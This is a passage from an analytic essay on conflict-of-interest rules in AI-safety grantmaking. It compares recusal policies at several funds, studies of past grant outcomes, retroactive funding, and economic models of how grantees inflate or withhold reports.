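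The choice depends on how strong the tie is, whether another suitable reviewer exists, and how likely the tie is to cause bias or appear unfair. Staff face no penalty for declaring too much, but failing to declare a conflict can count as a performance issue.

An advance list has an advantage over a declaration made when an application arrives, because the investigator writes it before he has a particular grant to protect and so has little reason to play down a friendship. Once a friend has applied, he may badly want the project to go ahead, and may persuade himself that they were never all that close.

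*COI policies for grantmakers* proposes grading conflicts instead, with housemates and co-workers as "moderate" and partners and close relatives as "high". Grantmakers who want privacy could say only that they have a conflict and should not be involved, and the programme would not ask for more. The post also quotes an unnamed grant programme's rule that people may propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves. That programme screens such proposals more carefully, and treats grants to romantic partners as the main conflict it cannot resolve.

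Medical research funders can be much stricter about professional ties. Cancer Research UK's *Conflicts of interest guidance for committee members and peer reviewers* bars people from reviewing an application if they are even a minor collaborator on it, wrote a letter supporting it, or work at the same institution as the lead applicant. Lead applicants also may not consider applications that directly compete with their own. A large charity can probably still find enough reviewers under these rules because many institutions employ cancer scientists. In a field as small as alignment, the same rules would exclude a large share of the people who understand the work.

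### A housemate applies for $80,000

Suppose our researcher shares a house with one of the people judging her application. The table shows what that judge may do under each set of rules if he declares the tie.

| Rules | What the housemate may do | Who decides whether the tie matters |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020 draft | Discuss and vote, unless the two also have a financial or professional tie | Nobody, since the draft does not cover housemates |
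| Habryka's 2020 draft | Discuss and vote; the fund publishes the tie if he votes and she gets the grant | The manager himself |
| EA Funds' internal policy | Give an opinion as a referee, but by default not discuss or vote | The fund's chair, with the executive director in hard cases |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Anything from leading the investigation to nothing | The legal team |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Answer questions, but not join the discussion or fund her | The recommenders, by vote |
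| *COI policies for grantmakers* | Take part, after telling the programme | Someone in a role like human resources, if he is unsure |
| Lightcone Commons announcement | Recommend her like anyone else | Each funder, by choosing whose advice to follow |

The rules differ most when somebody else could judge the application well. If another manager also understands probes, EA Funds can pass the case to that person, while the housemate could still vote under Habryka's draft.

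If nobody else understands probes, the policies lead to more similar results. EA Funds' policy discusses a nearly identical case, in which an applicant for technical safety research funding lives with the only person who knows the area. EA Funds would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If the others were too busy or had poor judgement, it would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps with the trustees, and might make the grant anyway. At Open Philanthropy, the lack of another reviewer would count in favour of keeping the housemate involved. The applicant could therefore get her $80,000 under any of these policies, but at EA Funds a senior person would first have to agree to the exception. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule is firmer because another recommender would have to want to fund her.

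"Housemate" covers a wide range of relationships. Habryka had lived in group houses with 18 or more people and barely knew some of his housemates. He suggested treating houses of up to about seven people differently from larger ones. A manager might spend less time with a housemate in a large house than with a colleague he has lunch with every week. The policies that leave the decision to a chair or legal team can account for these differences without a special rule.

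If the housemate were her partner, there would be much less disagreement. Habryka's draft, EA Funds' policy and even the permissive programme quoted in *COI policies for grantmakers* would normally keep him from deciding.

The written rules are no stricter for an $800,000 request than for an $8,000 one, although a legal team or a chair might well take more care over the larger sum.

The Transformative AI Fund, the obvious place for the researcher to apply now, has not set out its own conflict rule in its EA Funds launch announcement or on its page, though EA Funds' general policy presumably covers it. If she lived with Lundin, the fund's head, the decision would fall to his new associate or to Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, whose background is in global poverty research and policy. Parikh could help as an adviser. A full-time team has more hours for each application than the old committee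 had, but fewer people to take over when someone withdraws.

### Recusal in the S-process

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund look through the applications and declare their conflicts of interest before the first meeting. At that meeting they vote on each conflict, and they vote again if a new one comes up later. A conflicted recommender may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion, and cannot give the applicant any of the money he controls.

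Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been a recommender four times, described these rules after his first round in 2021. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he reports that the core process has since stayed the same, apart from a new preliminary round. He observed in 2021 that being barred from funding an applicant mattered less than one might think. Money goes to the applicants that individual recommenders are most enthusiastic about, and no majority is needed, so other recommenders often make up for the missing support.

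Suppose five managers vote on our researcher's grant by simple majority, and three of them support her, including her housemate. She wins three to two. If the housemate withdraws, the vote is tied and she gets nothing. Now suppose the five use the S-process, each with $200,000 to allocate, and the three supporters all think her project deserves the full $80,000 before anything else. If the housemate takes part, the three supporters pay about $27,000 each. If he withdraws, the other two pay $40,000 each and she still gets $80,000, because the two opponents can't stop them.

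If the housemate is her only supporter, however, she loses the majority vote with or without him. In the S-process, he could give her the whole $80,000 from his own allocation unless the funder stepped in, but if he were recused she would get nothing. Mowshowitz's point therefore holds only when other evaluators also support the applicant. Otherwise, an S-process fund needs recusal more than a committee does, because one friend's support can be enough to fund the grant.

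The 2025 round may illustrate this. The group of six recommenders that included Soares recommended $46,000 for his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while a separate group of three recommended $1,561,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute had the third-largest total on the published list, though most of it depended on matching donations. If the usual rule applied, Soares could not fund his own institute, so it reached that total without his support. These figures don't show what his group would have recommended if he had been free to take part.

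A recommender who is barred from judging his own organisation can still affect its chances through the other grants he makes. Suppose a colleague has $100,000 and wants to fund a training programme that needs $80,000, then give what is left to the recommender's organisation. If the recommender doesn't support the training programme, she pays for all of it and has $20,000 left. If he does, they split the cost and she has $60,000 left. He has broken no rule, and he may sincerely like the training programme. Cancer Research UK's ban on judging direct competitors would prevent this, but in a round where nearly every applicant competes for the same money, it would also exclude anyone whose organisation had applied. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the S-process to some extent, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

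He was more concerned about weaker ties. His 2021 advice on how to get more money from the process included associating with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest. If several recommenders know and like an applicant but none of them lives with the applicant, the applicant benefits from that familiarity and no recommender has to recuse themselves.

The colleagues who step in may also know very little about the project. The 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after filtering, and recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, or less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz says he spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. A recommender may therefore rely heavily on the conflicted person's answers to questions.

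Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method, but Habryka's July 2026 announcement contains no recusal rule. Evaluators may recommend any organisation or individual, and funders can't block one another's grants. By default, every funder and evaluator can see how each evaluator ranks the projects, and Habryka encourages them to debate the rankings. This fits his view in 2020, when he preferred to disclose conflicts and let others judge.

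Visible rankings allow a funder to spot that an evaluator has put an obscure researcher near the top, but not that the two live together. Evaluators may also use pseudonyms, which makes it even harder for a funder to check for ties, though Habryka expects pseudonymous evaluators to attract less money. Sticking to the fields they know, as Mowshowitz plans to, should improve evaluators' judgement and save time, but it also means more projects will depend on a single evaluator, who in a narrow field may well know the applicant.

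Funders on the platform can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. The funders can review each grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out with no review. Under the last option, a housemate with such a budget could pay our researcher directly, and the announcement contains nothing to prevent it.

Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money is passing through this system. The fund's closing announcement mentions conflicts only in connection with fees. A commenter replied that bias in where the money goes is the more important problem, since many recipients will surely be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. It is unclear whether the old managers still have to follow EA Funds' recusal policy when they allocate this money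 through the Commons, and donors who gave under that policy might reasonably want to know.

### Who should rule on a conflict

The person with a conflict of interest knows the most about it but is the worst placed to judge it. Before the 2020 draft, a Long-Term Future Fund manager with a possible conflict would describe it in the fund's voting spreadsheet, and the other managers would decide whether he should withdraw. Habryka said that, up to then, the others had always agreed with the manager's own view. That may show that managers judged themselves well, but it may also show that people don't like to overrule a colleague they have to keep working with.

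Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund vote on each other's conflicts too. They work together for only one round at a time, so they have less reason to avoid offending each other. But several may have conflicts of their own to declare, which gives them a reason to be lenient in the hope that others will be lenient with them.

Open Philanthropy's legal team is further from the friendships, though it answers to the same leaders as the investigators. A small fund has no legal team, but it could ask one person to do the job. The commenter who proposed the pub test suggested that managers tell a third party in the organisation about any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced them. The third party would choose a response and keep a private record. One exchange of emails might be enough. Australia's public service does something similar, including for grants. An agency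 head or senior manager decides how to handle each declared conflict, and the department keeps the record in case anyone raises the matter later.

Habryka raised the possibility of a small external board for difficult cases, staffed by default from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another commenter suggested the Centre's trustees. Habryka came to think a board was probably a bad idea. Its members would have even less time than the fund managers, and in his experience dysfunctional organisations often add one board on top of another, spreading responsibility more thinly each time until nobody has anything at stake and simple tasks take weeks. He thought the most successful companies avoided this problem and charities suffered from it.

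One commenter replied that charities lack the customers and competitors that keep companies honest. The same commenter noted that companies also turn to outside boards when they need legitimacy that markets can't provide, and gave Facebook as an example. A board could also be useful with very little time, because its job would be to prevent huge errors, not to find the best answer in every case. Another commenter doubted that respected people would want to join a board whose role was to make a lax policy look respectable.

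Habryka's objection is more convincing against a board that re-examines grants than against one that only rules on conflicts of interest. A board member would need to understand probes to judge our researcher's project, but not to rule that a man shouldn't vote on $80,000 for the woman he shares a house with. She would need some knowledge of the field to decide whether anyone else could evaluate the project, but she could ask others. There is a real danger of spreading responsibility, but naming one person to make the ruling would avoid most of it.

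A board or legal team can't act on a tie that nobody reports. Even when a tie is reported and they rule strictly on it, the applicant still needs someone to judge her work. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), on a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons some great ideas went unfunded. That round had 654 applications and 42 grants.

EA Funds passes such applications to another grantmaker, which should be easier now that funders share applications. But an application passed to another funder may reach the same person. Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. If someone who had lived with him applied to all three, each would need to find another evaluator.

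## The case for judging finished work from outside

Recusal rules and trusted insiders both affect decisions that a fund makes before any work exists. Once our researcher has finished, a stranger who isn't her friend can read her paper and run her code, so the funder no longer has to rely on her co-authors' opinion of her. Some people therefore want funders to rely less on what applicants and their friends say and more on what past grants produced.

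Ben Hoskin, who writes as Larks and argued for strict recusal in the 2020 debate, has defended this view at length. He worried that funders who look for brilliant individuals end up giving too much to good talkers and to people they know socially. He thought public evidence was less biased, and readers could check most of it.

Hoskin made an exception for new organisations, which have no record to judge. He argued that people who know the founders well should fund them first, and that larger pools of less expert funders can take over as results accumulate, much as a start-up moves from early investors to the stock market. But he thought even the insiders should give past results more weight, to correct their own biases.

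### What became of 23 early grants

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how much an outsider could learn about the fund's results. Ozzie Gooen, who had criticized Habryka's draft conflict policy, suggested the project. Sempere chose the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which gave grantees at least two years to produce something. The April round was much larger, with $875,150 for 21 grantees, according to the fund's *April 2019* announcement.

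Sempere ran brief searches on Google and on two forums where people in the field publish, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He mostly did not contact grantees, because that would have taken much more effort and he and Gooen wanted to see how much they could learn from public information. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved the fund's stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

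| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants because of perceived conflicts of interest, even though he was from outside the fund. Those grants were worth $195,000, nearly a fifth of the money.

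The six grants he could learn little about received more money than any other group. At first he took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Depending on how many of the six succeeded, between 11 and 17 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 48 to 74 per cent.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One concerned Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated that the fund had paid only a few cents per view, and he rated the grant more successful than expected. But he could not say whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor, which mattered more.

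The other was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Sempere found it hard to assess without knowing Russian, so he made an exception and wrote to Matyuhin, who replied that the grant had kept the centre running until it could support itself. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. He had relied on the grantee's self-report because he didn't have enough public information.

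Sempere kept the rest private because he thought most of the grantees had probably taken sensible risks, and a public verdict of failure could hurt them or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would do the most harm to the person it was about. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. One person funded in 2019 volunteered to have their assessment published, though another commenter suspected that this person was among the five Sempere had left out.

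The head of EA Funds at the time welcomed the study and wanted more like it. He suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that scored more than 120 points in forum votes, whatever its conclusions, because he did not want to reward people for telling the fund what it wanted to hear. He admitted that people could game such a prize. The prize would also reward evaluations that forum readers liked, and many of those readers knew the grantees.

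Someone who helped with the project and read the full version said that few of the results were surprising, and that regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of them. This may mean that people in the field already know who does good work, but some agreement was to be expected even if the shared impression was wrong, because Sempere had searched the same forums those readers followed.

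### Reading a success rate

Sempere was a little disappointed by what he called a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, though he thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. One commenter thought instead that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another pointed out that, excluding the unknowns, about as many grants had beaten expectations as had fallen short, which suggested that the managers forecast well.

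The same figures fit all three readings because the fund had not published its expectations in advance. *Should EA grantmakers make p(success) public* proposes that grantmakers publish the probability of success they assign to each grant. If the Long-Term Future Fund had given each of the 23 projects a 50 per cent chance, it would have expected 11 or 12 successes, and Sempere's count of at least 11 would suggest that its managers had judged well. If it had given each a 20 per cent chance, it would have expected about five, and either its managers would have been far too pessimistic or Sempere too generous.

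A count of successes also ignores their size. One commenter noted that a single grant could have produced 99 per cent of the total value, and that Sempere might have marked that grant as a disappointment. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the study's main weaknesses.

Even with a perfect measure of outcomes, a funder would sometimes misjudge a good grantmaker. If a grantmaker backs ten excellent projects that each have a 10 per cent chance of great success, the chance that none succeeds is 35 per cent. A funder who dropped every grantmaker with no successes after ten grants would lose about a third of those who choose this well.

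### Hoskin's annual reviews

Hoskin reviewed whole organisations instead of individual grants. Every year from 2016 to 2021, he read the research that AI safety organisations had produced and compared it with their budgets, as a stock analyst might. He relied mostly on public information, but also emailed a few simple questions.

He counted papers and gave little weight to outreach, because it was hard to say who deserved credit for the growing interest in AI safety and because he believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers with good technical work. This approach undervalues an organisation whose main achievement is a private conversation with a regulator. He also acknowledged that he had not checked all the proofs in the papers he reviewed.

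He divided each organisation's cash and pledged grants by its next annual budget to judge how urgently it needed money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2 million in 2022, so its money would last roughly 1.2 years.

In his 2021 review, Hoskin also looked at Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students in AI. He scanned the abstracts of papers by the students chosen in 2018 and 2019. More than half of the students appeared to have published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had helped write a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told him that it had not meant the fellowship to be specific to safety and that part of the purpose was to build a community. Hoskin saw little evidence that the fellows worked together. His count is damaging mainly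 if the fellowship was meant to produce safety research, which is a reason for funders to state their aims before anyone measures the results.

Hoskin had long held strict views on conflicts of interest and had criticised others for being lax. By 2021 he had many conflicts of his own, but a separate ethical obligation prevented him from listing them, so he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict over any organisation in the review. When a commenter asked him to label each conflict as mild or serious, he replied that he could not even reveal whether he had one with a particular group. Readers therefore could not tell which of his judgements to discount.

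He wrote his own donation decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their minds first, and stressed that it was not a recommendation. Although he believed in public evidence, he chose the Long-Term Future Fund partly because of information it had given him privately, which he thought was adequate. He had criticised the fund's public disclosure because the total on its website was about eight months and $3.5 million out of date. He also knew two of its four managers reasonably well.

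Hoskin later described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work and said he had never been sure how many people they helped. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, co-written by the researcher Gavin Leech, covers much of the same field, but guiding donations is not its main purpose. It suggests that readers who want to donate consider intermediaries such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so they would again have to trust a grantmaker.

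### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the only trace of the game online was the fund's own record of the grant. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator from 2020, which it had stopped developing.

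Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. He said most early-stage software projects produce nothing, and that the fund had approved this one when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. A manager at EA Funds believed the developer had worked the promised hours. Outsiders could search the web and find that no game had appeared, but they needed someone with inside information to tell them whether the developer had tried.

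Finishing the game might not have settled whether the grant was worthwhile. *Universal Paperclips*, a finished game about an AI that makes paperclips, attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. Its popularity was not in dispute, but one commenter knew of nobody who had taken up safety research because of it. Habryka knew several people who had come across safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth at least $100,000.

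Another commenter proposed that funds spend 2 per cent of their money on outside evaluation. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to spend on a review of three years' grants, which the commenter thought a competent person could do well in four to six months. EA Funds commissioned some retrospective work, but one of its managers said the organisation was unhappy with the results.

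EA Funds called the Long-Term Future Fund highly impactful when it announced the fund's closure in 2026, but cited no study of outcomes. Sempere had assessed less than 3 per cent of the fund's 820-odd grants. Manifund's account of its early successes, also published in 2026, is more specific, but it describes grants that Manifund itself arranged. The Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports will include the fund's own assessments of impact and cover private grants only in the totals.

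### Paying after the work is done

Retroactive funding ties payment directly to outside judgement. A philanthropist pays for finished work according to how valuable it proved. Researchers need income before then, so some versions add a backer, who pays at the start, and a certificate of impact, which entitles its owner to any later payment.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. The backer gives the researcher $50,000 in exchange for the certificate. Once she has done the work, a philanthropist examines the result and, if it is valuable, buys the certificate from the backer. If the project fails, the backer gets nothing. To break even on average, the backer therefore needs to receive at least $250,000 for a success, because 20 per cent of $250,000 is the $50,000 he paid.

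A cautious backer would want more. If he thinks a successful project has only an even chance of finding a buyer, his break-even price doubles to $500,000. If he is sure of a buyer but expects to wait two years, and could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, his break-even price is $302,500.

The arrangement lets people act on inside knowledge without asking a philanthropist to trust them. Our researcher's housemate could back her because he understands probes or because he likes her, and the philanthropist would not need to know which. If friendship leads him to misjudge her, he loses his own money. He also has a good reason to check whether she is working, and may be able to see for himself.

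Certificates work less well when a project could do serious harm. A project might have a 20 per cent chance of doing $500,000 worth of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing $1 million worth of damage. On average, it would do $100,000 more harm than good. But the backer doesn't pay for the damage, and a 20 per cent chance of selling a certificate for $500,000 is worth twice what he puts in. The philanthropist could refuse to buy certificates from projects that were reckless from the start, but she would then have to judge the original plan, which retroactive funding was supposed to spare her.

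The buyer also has to decide who deserves the credit. Our researcher's former collaborator supplied much of the idea, and someone else might have published the same result a month later. She can learn little about either from the finished paper.

In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, now at AI Impacts, ran a very small early trial called The Impact Purchase, in which they bought certificates for finished projects. Small purchases can show that people will sell the credit for past work, but they show little about whether investors would finance risky research in the hope of selling the credit later.

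A funder can get part of the same effect by holding back money until the grantee reaches agreed milestones. The manager at EA Funds thought this might have been a good idea for the video game. But he warned that agreeing on concrete criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. He was also nervous about demanding money back for poor progress unless both sides had defined "poor progress" at the start.

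### Direct grants on Lightcone Commons

At Lightcone Commons, direct grantors make the immediate grants, and a later round can refill their budgets. If a grantor pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back to the grantor's budget. If the round allocates $30,000, the project receives the other $20,000, for a total of $30,000. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the grantor has $10,000 less to give away.

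This resembles retroactive funding because someone takes an early risk and judges decide later whether to repay them. But here the grantor gets back no more than the original sum. Ten grants of $10,000, each with a 20 per cent chance of full repayment, would on average return $20,000 of the $100,000 spent. A grantor who wants to keep a budget intact therefore has an incentive to choose projects that the next round's evaluators are almost certain to like, rather than the long shots that hits-based funders want.

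Habryka partly allows for this by encouraging funders to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices evaluators later rate as highly impactful, and to repay part of the cost of projects that narrowly miss out. How much risk grantors take will depend on how generous funders are.

The timing also differs, because rounds are only three months apart and evaluators will often decide on repayment long before the research is finished. Our researcher might have little more than her pilot graph to show them, in which case they are giving a second opinion on her plan. The announcement also doesn't prevent a grantor from serving as an evaluator, so a grantor could help refill his own budget by ranking his own grantee highly.

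### Work that outsiders cannot see

Hoskin described a dilemma in funding research that is too dangerous to publish. Funders who accept a researcher's assurance that secret work is important invite charlatans, but refusing to fund anything they can't read gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas. He offered no solution. Outside review can't provide one unless the reviewer can see the secret work, and that requires the kind of trust outside review was meant to replace.

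Silence about an ordinary project is easier to interpret. In *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*, a question he posted alongside his study, Sempere argued that silence should lower an evaluator's opinion, because people usually write about their successes and not their failures. Suppose that 50 of 100 projects succeed, and that 40 of the successes and 10 of the failures leave a public trace. Of the 50 silent projects, 10 succeeded, so silence lowers the probability of success from 50 per cent to 20. If only 25 of the successes had left a trace, the probability would fall only to 38 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how often good work in a field stays private.

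One participant accepted Sempere's reasoning but thought that a public review of one person should say only that the outcome was unclear, since someone whose book never appeared might have had cancer. The participant would have been comfortable lowering their opinion of the whole round if seven out of ten grants had left no trace.

Others worried that public reviews would deter applicants, especially those with speculative ideas that might look wasteful to outsiders. An evaluator can make unfair reviews less likely by showing grantees a draft, as Hoskin did with more than twenty organisations in 2021. Sharing drafts takes time and gives grantees a chance to shape the verdict.

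Finding a reviewer without ties is also difficult. Hoskin noted that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had either received its money or might want it. Funders would also like to hire the outside reviewers who do good work. Habryka now hopes to recruit both Hoskin and Leech as evaluators for Lightcone Commons, though neither had agreed when he named them.

### Using AI to check more grants

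Hoskin gave up partly because the work was laborious, and Sempere limited himself to quick searches for a similar reason. Sempere could imagine automating some of the work, perhaps using the reviews that grantees already send in. A commenter on *Review of past grants* suggested automatically sending each grantee a form that quotes the original application and asks how well the project met its aims. A person would audit a random sample of the answers to encourage honesty.

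It is easier to check that a grant exists than to judge the work it funded. In 2026 Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, ran an automated check on a Long-Term Future Fund grant for work on technical safety standards. The software found the same recipient and amount in a copy of the fund's records and marked the grant as confirmed, with 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to the entry in the records, not to whether the grantees produced any standards or whether the standards were good.

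Funders already use AI to help assess applications. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators a generous allowance for using language models, as well as its own tools. It also gives every application a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A comment on the announcement described five to ten uses of AI in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process this year. One tool suggests improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist of seven features of the most useful past notes.

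These tools may save time, but the announcement gives no error rates, and a better-written note can still contain a bad judgement. A funder could test an AI reviewer on finished projects that several experts had graded independently. The set should include failed projects with good write-ups and successful ones with bad write-ups, since a system that favours good writing would do well on most other examples. It should also include unpublished projects, to check whether the system wrongly grades them as failures because they weren't published.

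An AI system that could rerun our researcher's experiments would spare the fund manager days of reading and might well catch a broken script. But it could not discover the ten failed versions of the pilot if the researcher had deleted them. To find out about those, the funder would have to require her to keep complete logs from the first day of the grant.

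## How far grantees' own reports can mislead

Our researcher could report selectively by leaving her ten failed pilots out of her application, and every sentence in it could still be true. She would be making a false statement if she claimed to have tested the probe on a model she never ran. Favourable framing is harder to identify, as when she wrote that the method "does not yet generalise" after her probe failed on two models out of three. She might also mislead the funder unintentionally, if she says she would have given up without the grant and sincerely believes it, but would in fact have found another way to do the work.

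Each fault needs a different check. Asking for the code may expose a false claim, complete logs would reveal the missing runs, and a reader who understands probes can recognize the misleading framing. None of these checks would correct a grantee's sincere mistake about counterfactual impact, because she is hiding nothing. One grantee in Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022), Luca De Leo, was "90% sure" that filling in the application form was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do". He may be right, but he can't observe how his life would have gone if he hadn't applied.

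A report can mislead badly even when its facts are correct. Spencer Greenberg's team at ClearerThinking repeats recent psychology experiments to see whether they give the same results. Nine of eleven did, according to Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025). The team now worries less about p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one looks significant, than about what it calls "importance hacking", which means writing up a result of little value so that reviewers mistake it for an important one.

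### Subtracting the exaggeration

Suppose every report equals a project's true value plus some inflation, and the funder knows the average inflation and subtracts it. If all grantees add 2 points, the funder subtracts 2 points from every report and recovers each project's true value.

Inflation becomes a problem when grantees inflate their reports by different amounts. Suppose two projects are each worth 6, and one grantee reports 6 while the other reports 8. The funder subtracts the average inflation of 1 from both reports, rating the candid grantee's project 5 and the other 7. If renewal requires a 6, the candid grantee loses her funding.

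She can protect herself by adding 2 points next time. Once the funder notices and subtracts 2 from everyone, both projects are back at 6. Neither grantee has gained anything, but the first to stop adding points would be scored at 4.

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia worked out a fuller version in *Reporting Bias* (2000), about company managers who report earnings to the stock market. A manager gains from a higher share price, but distorting the accounts also harms her, and each further point of distortion harms her more than the one before. She inflates her report by βx/c, where β is how strongly the price responds to the report, x is how much she cares about the price, and c is how quickly the harm from distortion rises. Investors who knew x could calculate the inflation exactly and subtract it. If they don't know x, they can't tell whether a high report reflects a good year or a strong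 motive to exaggerate, so they learn less from it.

For a grantee, x is roughly how badly she needs the renewal. If β and c are both 1, the two grantees above could be a researcher who can live without the money, who has an x of 0 and reports candidly, and one whose rent depends on it, who might have an x of 2 and add 2 points. If the funder gave reports half as much weight, the second researcher would add only 1 point. Funders who rely less on reports should therefore get more honest ones, but they also make less use of the accurate information in them.

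Uneven inflation also makes outstanding projects harder to spot, which is a serious problem for a hits-based funder. Suppose true values and inflation are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If a report is 6 points above average, the project could be very good or the report could be heavily inflated, so the funder's best guess is that the project's true value is 3 points above average.

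### Reading silence

Grantees who won't lie can still leave things out. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained why this might not help them. Suppose projects are worth anything from 1 to 10, with equal numbers at each value, and grantees can either prove their result or say nothing. If the funder assumed that silent projects were average, at 5.5, everyone with a 6 or more would speak up. The silent projects would then average 3, so grantees with a 4 or a 5 would speak up too. The rest would average 2, so grantees with a 3 would speak up as well. The same reasoning applies to the 2s, which leaves only the 1s with nothing to gain by speaking, so the funder can assume that a silent project is worth 1.

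This argument fails if the funder doesn't know what the grantee could have reported, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Imagine 100 such grantees, half of whom can't report anything because their experiments are unfinished or their findings are dangerous. These 50 projects are worth 5.5 on average. Among the other 50 grantees, the 20 with results from 1 to 4 can stay silent and be mistaken for grantees who can't report. The 70 silent projects average about 4.6, so even a grantee with a 4 has no reason to report it. The funder overrates a silent project worth 1 by about 3.6 points and underrates one worth 9 by more than 4. Alignment funders are mostly in this position, because some grantees who ask for privacy have good reasons for it.

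### Fixing milestones in advance

A funder can remove some excuses by agreeing with the grantee beforehand on what she will report and when. Suppose each of our researcher's eleven pilots had an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance of at least one lucky success would be 43 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if she had named a single version in advance. A deadline also makes silence more informative, because the funder knows a report was due.

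When research is uncertain, it makes more sense for a grantee to promise a test than a result. A grantee developing a probe, for example, could agree to run it on three named models by the sixth month and report every score. A null result would then meet the milestone, so she would have no reason to hide it.

A grantee could still choose milestones that she has already privately reached. She could also meet every milestone with work she would have done without the grant. Milestones can also go out of date when a project changes, as they would have for Neuronpedia, which began as a game.

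Even a clear milestone may not settle whether a grant succeeded. Alexander funded a campaign to bring approval voting to Seattle's primaries, which would let people vote for as many candidates as they like. After the proposal qualified for the ballot, the city council added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, which narrowly won. The grant failed by its original milestone, but Seattle will have a new voting system in 2027. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander asks whether this counts as a success and says it is unclear whether the new system is any good, but he includes it in his closing list of grantees' accomplishments.

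### What the S-process rewarded

Mowshowitz saw how applicants' claims affected funding decisions in 2021, when he was one of six recommenders who allocated $9.6 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He listed ten things that would help an applicant get more money, but stressed that these were not the things he wanted applicants to do.

Applicants could gain by asking for a lot of money. By default, the software recommenders used assumed that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to two applicants equally, and stops giving when the next dollar is worth half as much. An applicant who says he could use $1 million gets $500,000, and one who says he could use $200,000 gets $100,000. Recommenders could adjust the curve, but Mowshowitz thought their adjustments fell far short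 of a full correction. An organisation with a real use for $200,000 therefore did better if it could also describe a use for $400,000, even if the extra money would only save it from having to raise funds next year.

Groups also benefited from a legible impact story, meaning an account of how the work does good that recommenders already recognised. A plan to write AI policy papers counted as doing something, as did general claims about gaining influence, though Mowshowitz doubted that these claims led anywhere. Groups with a series of small, concrete achievements looked competent. A group that had tried a few long shots without success could start to look as if something was wrong with it, which is hard to reconcile with hits-based giving.

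Ties to insiders helped applicants learn that the fund existed and what it looked for. Ties also helped because recommenders had no time to look closely at every reasonable applicant, so they often relied on what they or their friends already thought of people. Applicants with a credible effective altruist label also got the benefit of the doubt because recommenders expected them to avoid embarrassing or alarming anyone.

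Getting caught in a lie hurt applicants, although the clearest example was borderline. Some recommenders thought that an organisation had based its claims of impact on an invalid calculation, and it did not correct them after being told of the problem. It still received a lot of money, but substantially less than it would have otherwise. Mowshowitz agreed that the calculation was wrong, but he found plenty of impact when he did his own, and he thought that grantmakers put applicants under great pressure to make such claims. He wrote that there would have been no issue if the organisation had made no claim at all.

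Mowshowitz was describing a single round, and he had deep disagreements with effective altruism. Money was also plentiful in 2021, so an applicant usually only had to convince one recommender that funding the project was better than doing nothing. When money is tighter, recommenders have to compare good projects with each other, which may make a modest but credible claim worth less.

### Admitting failure when funders share information

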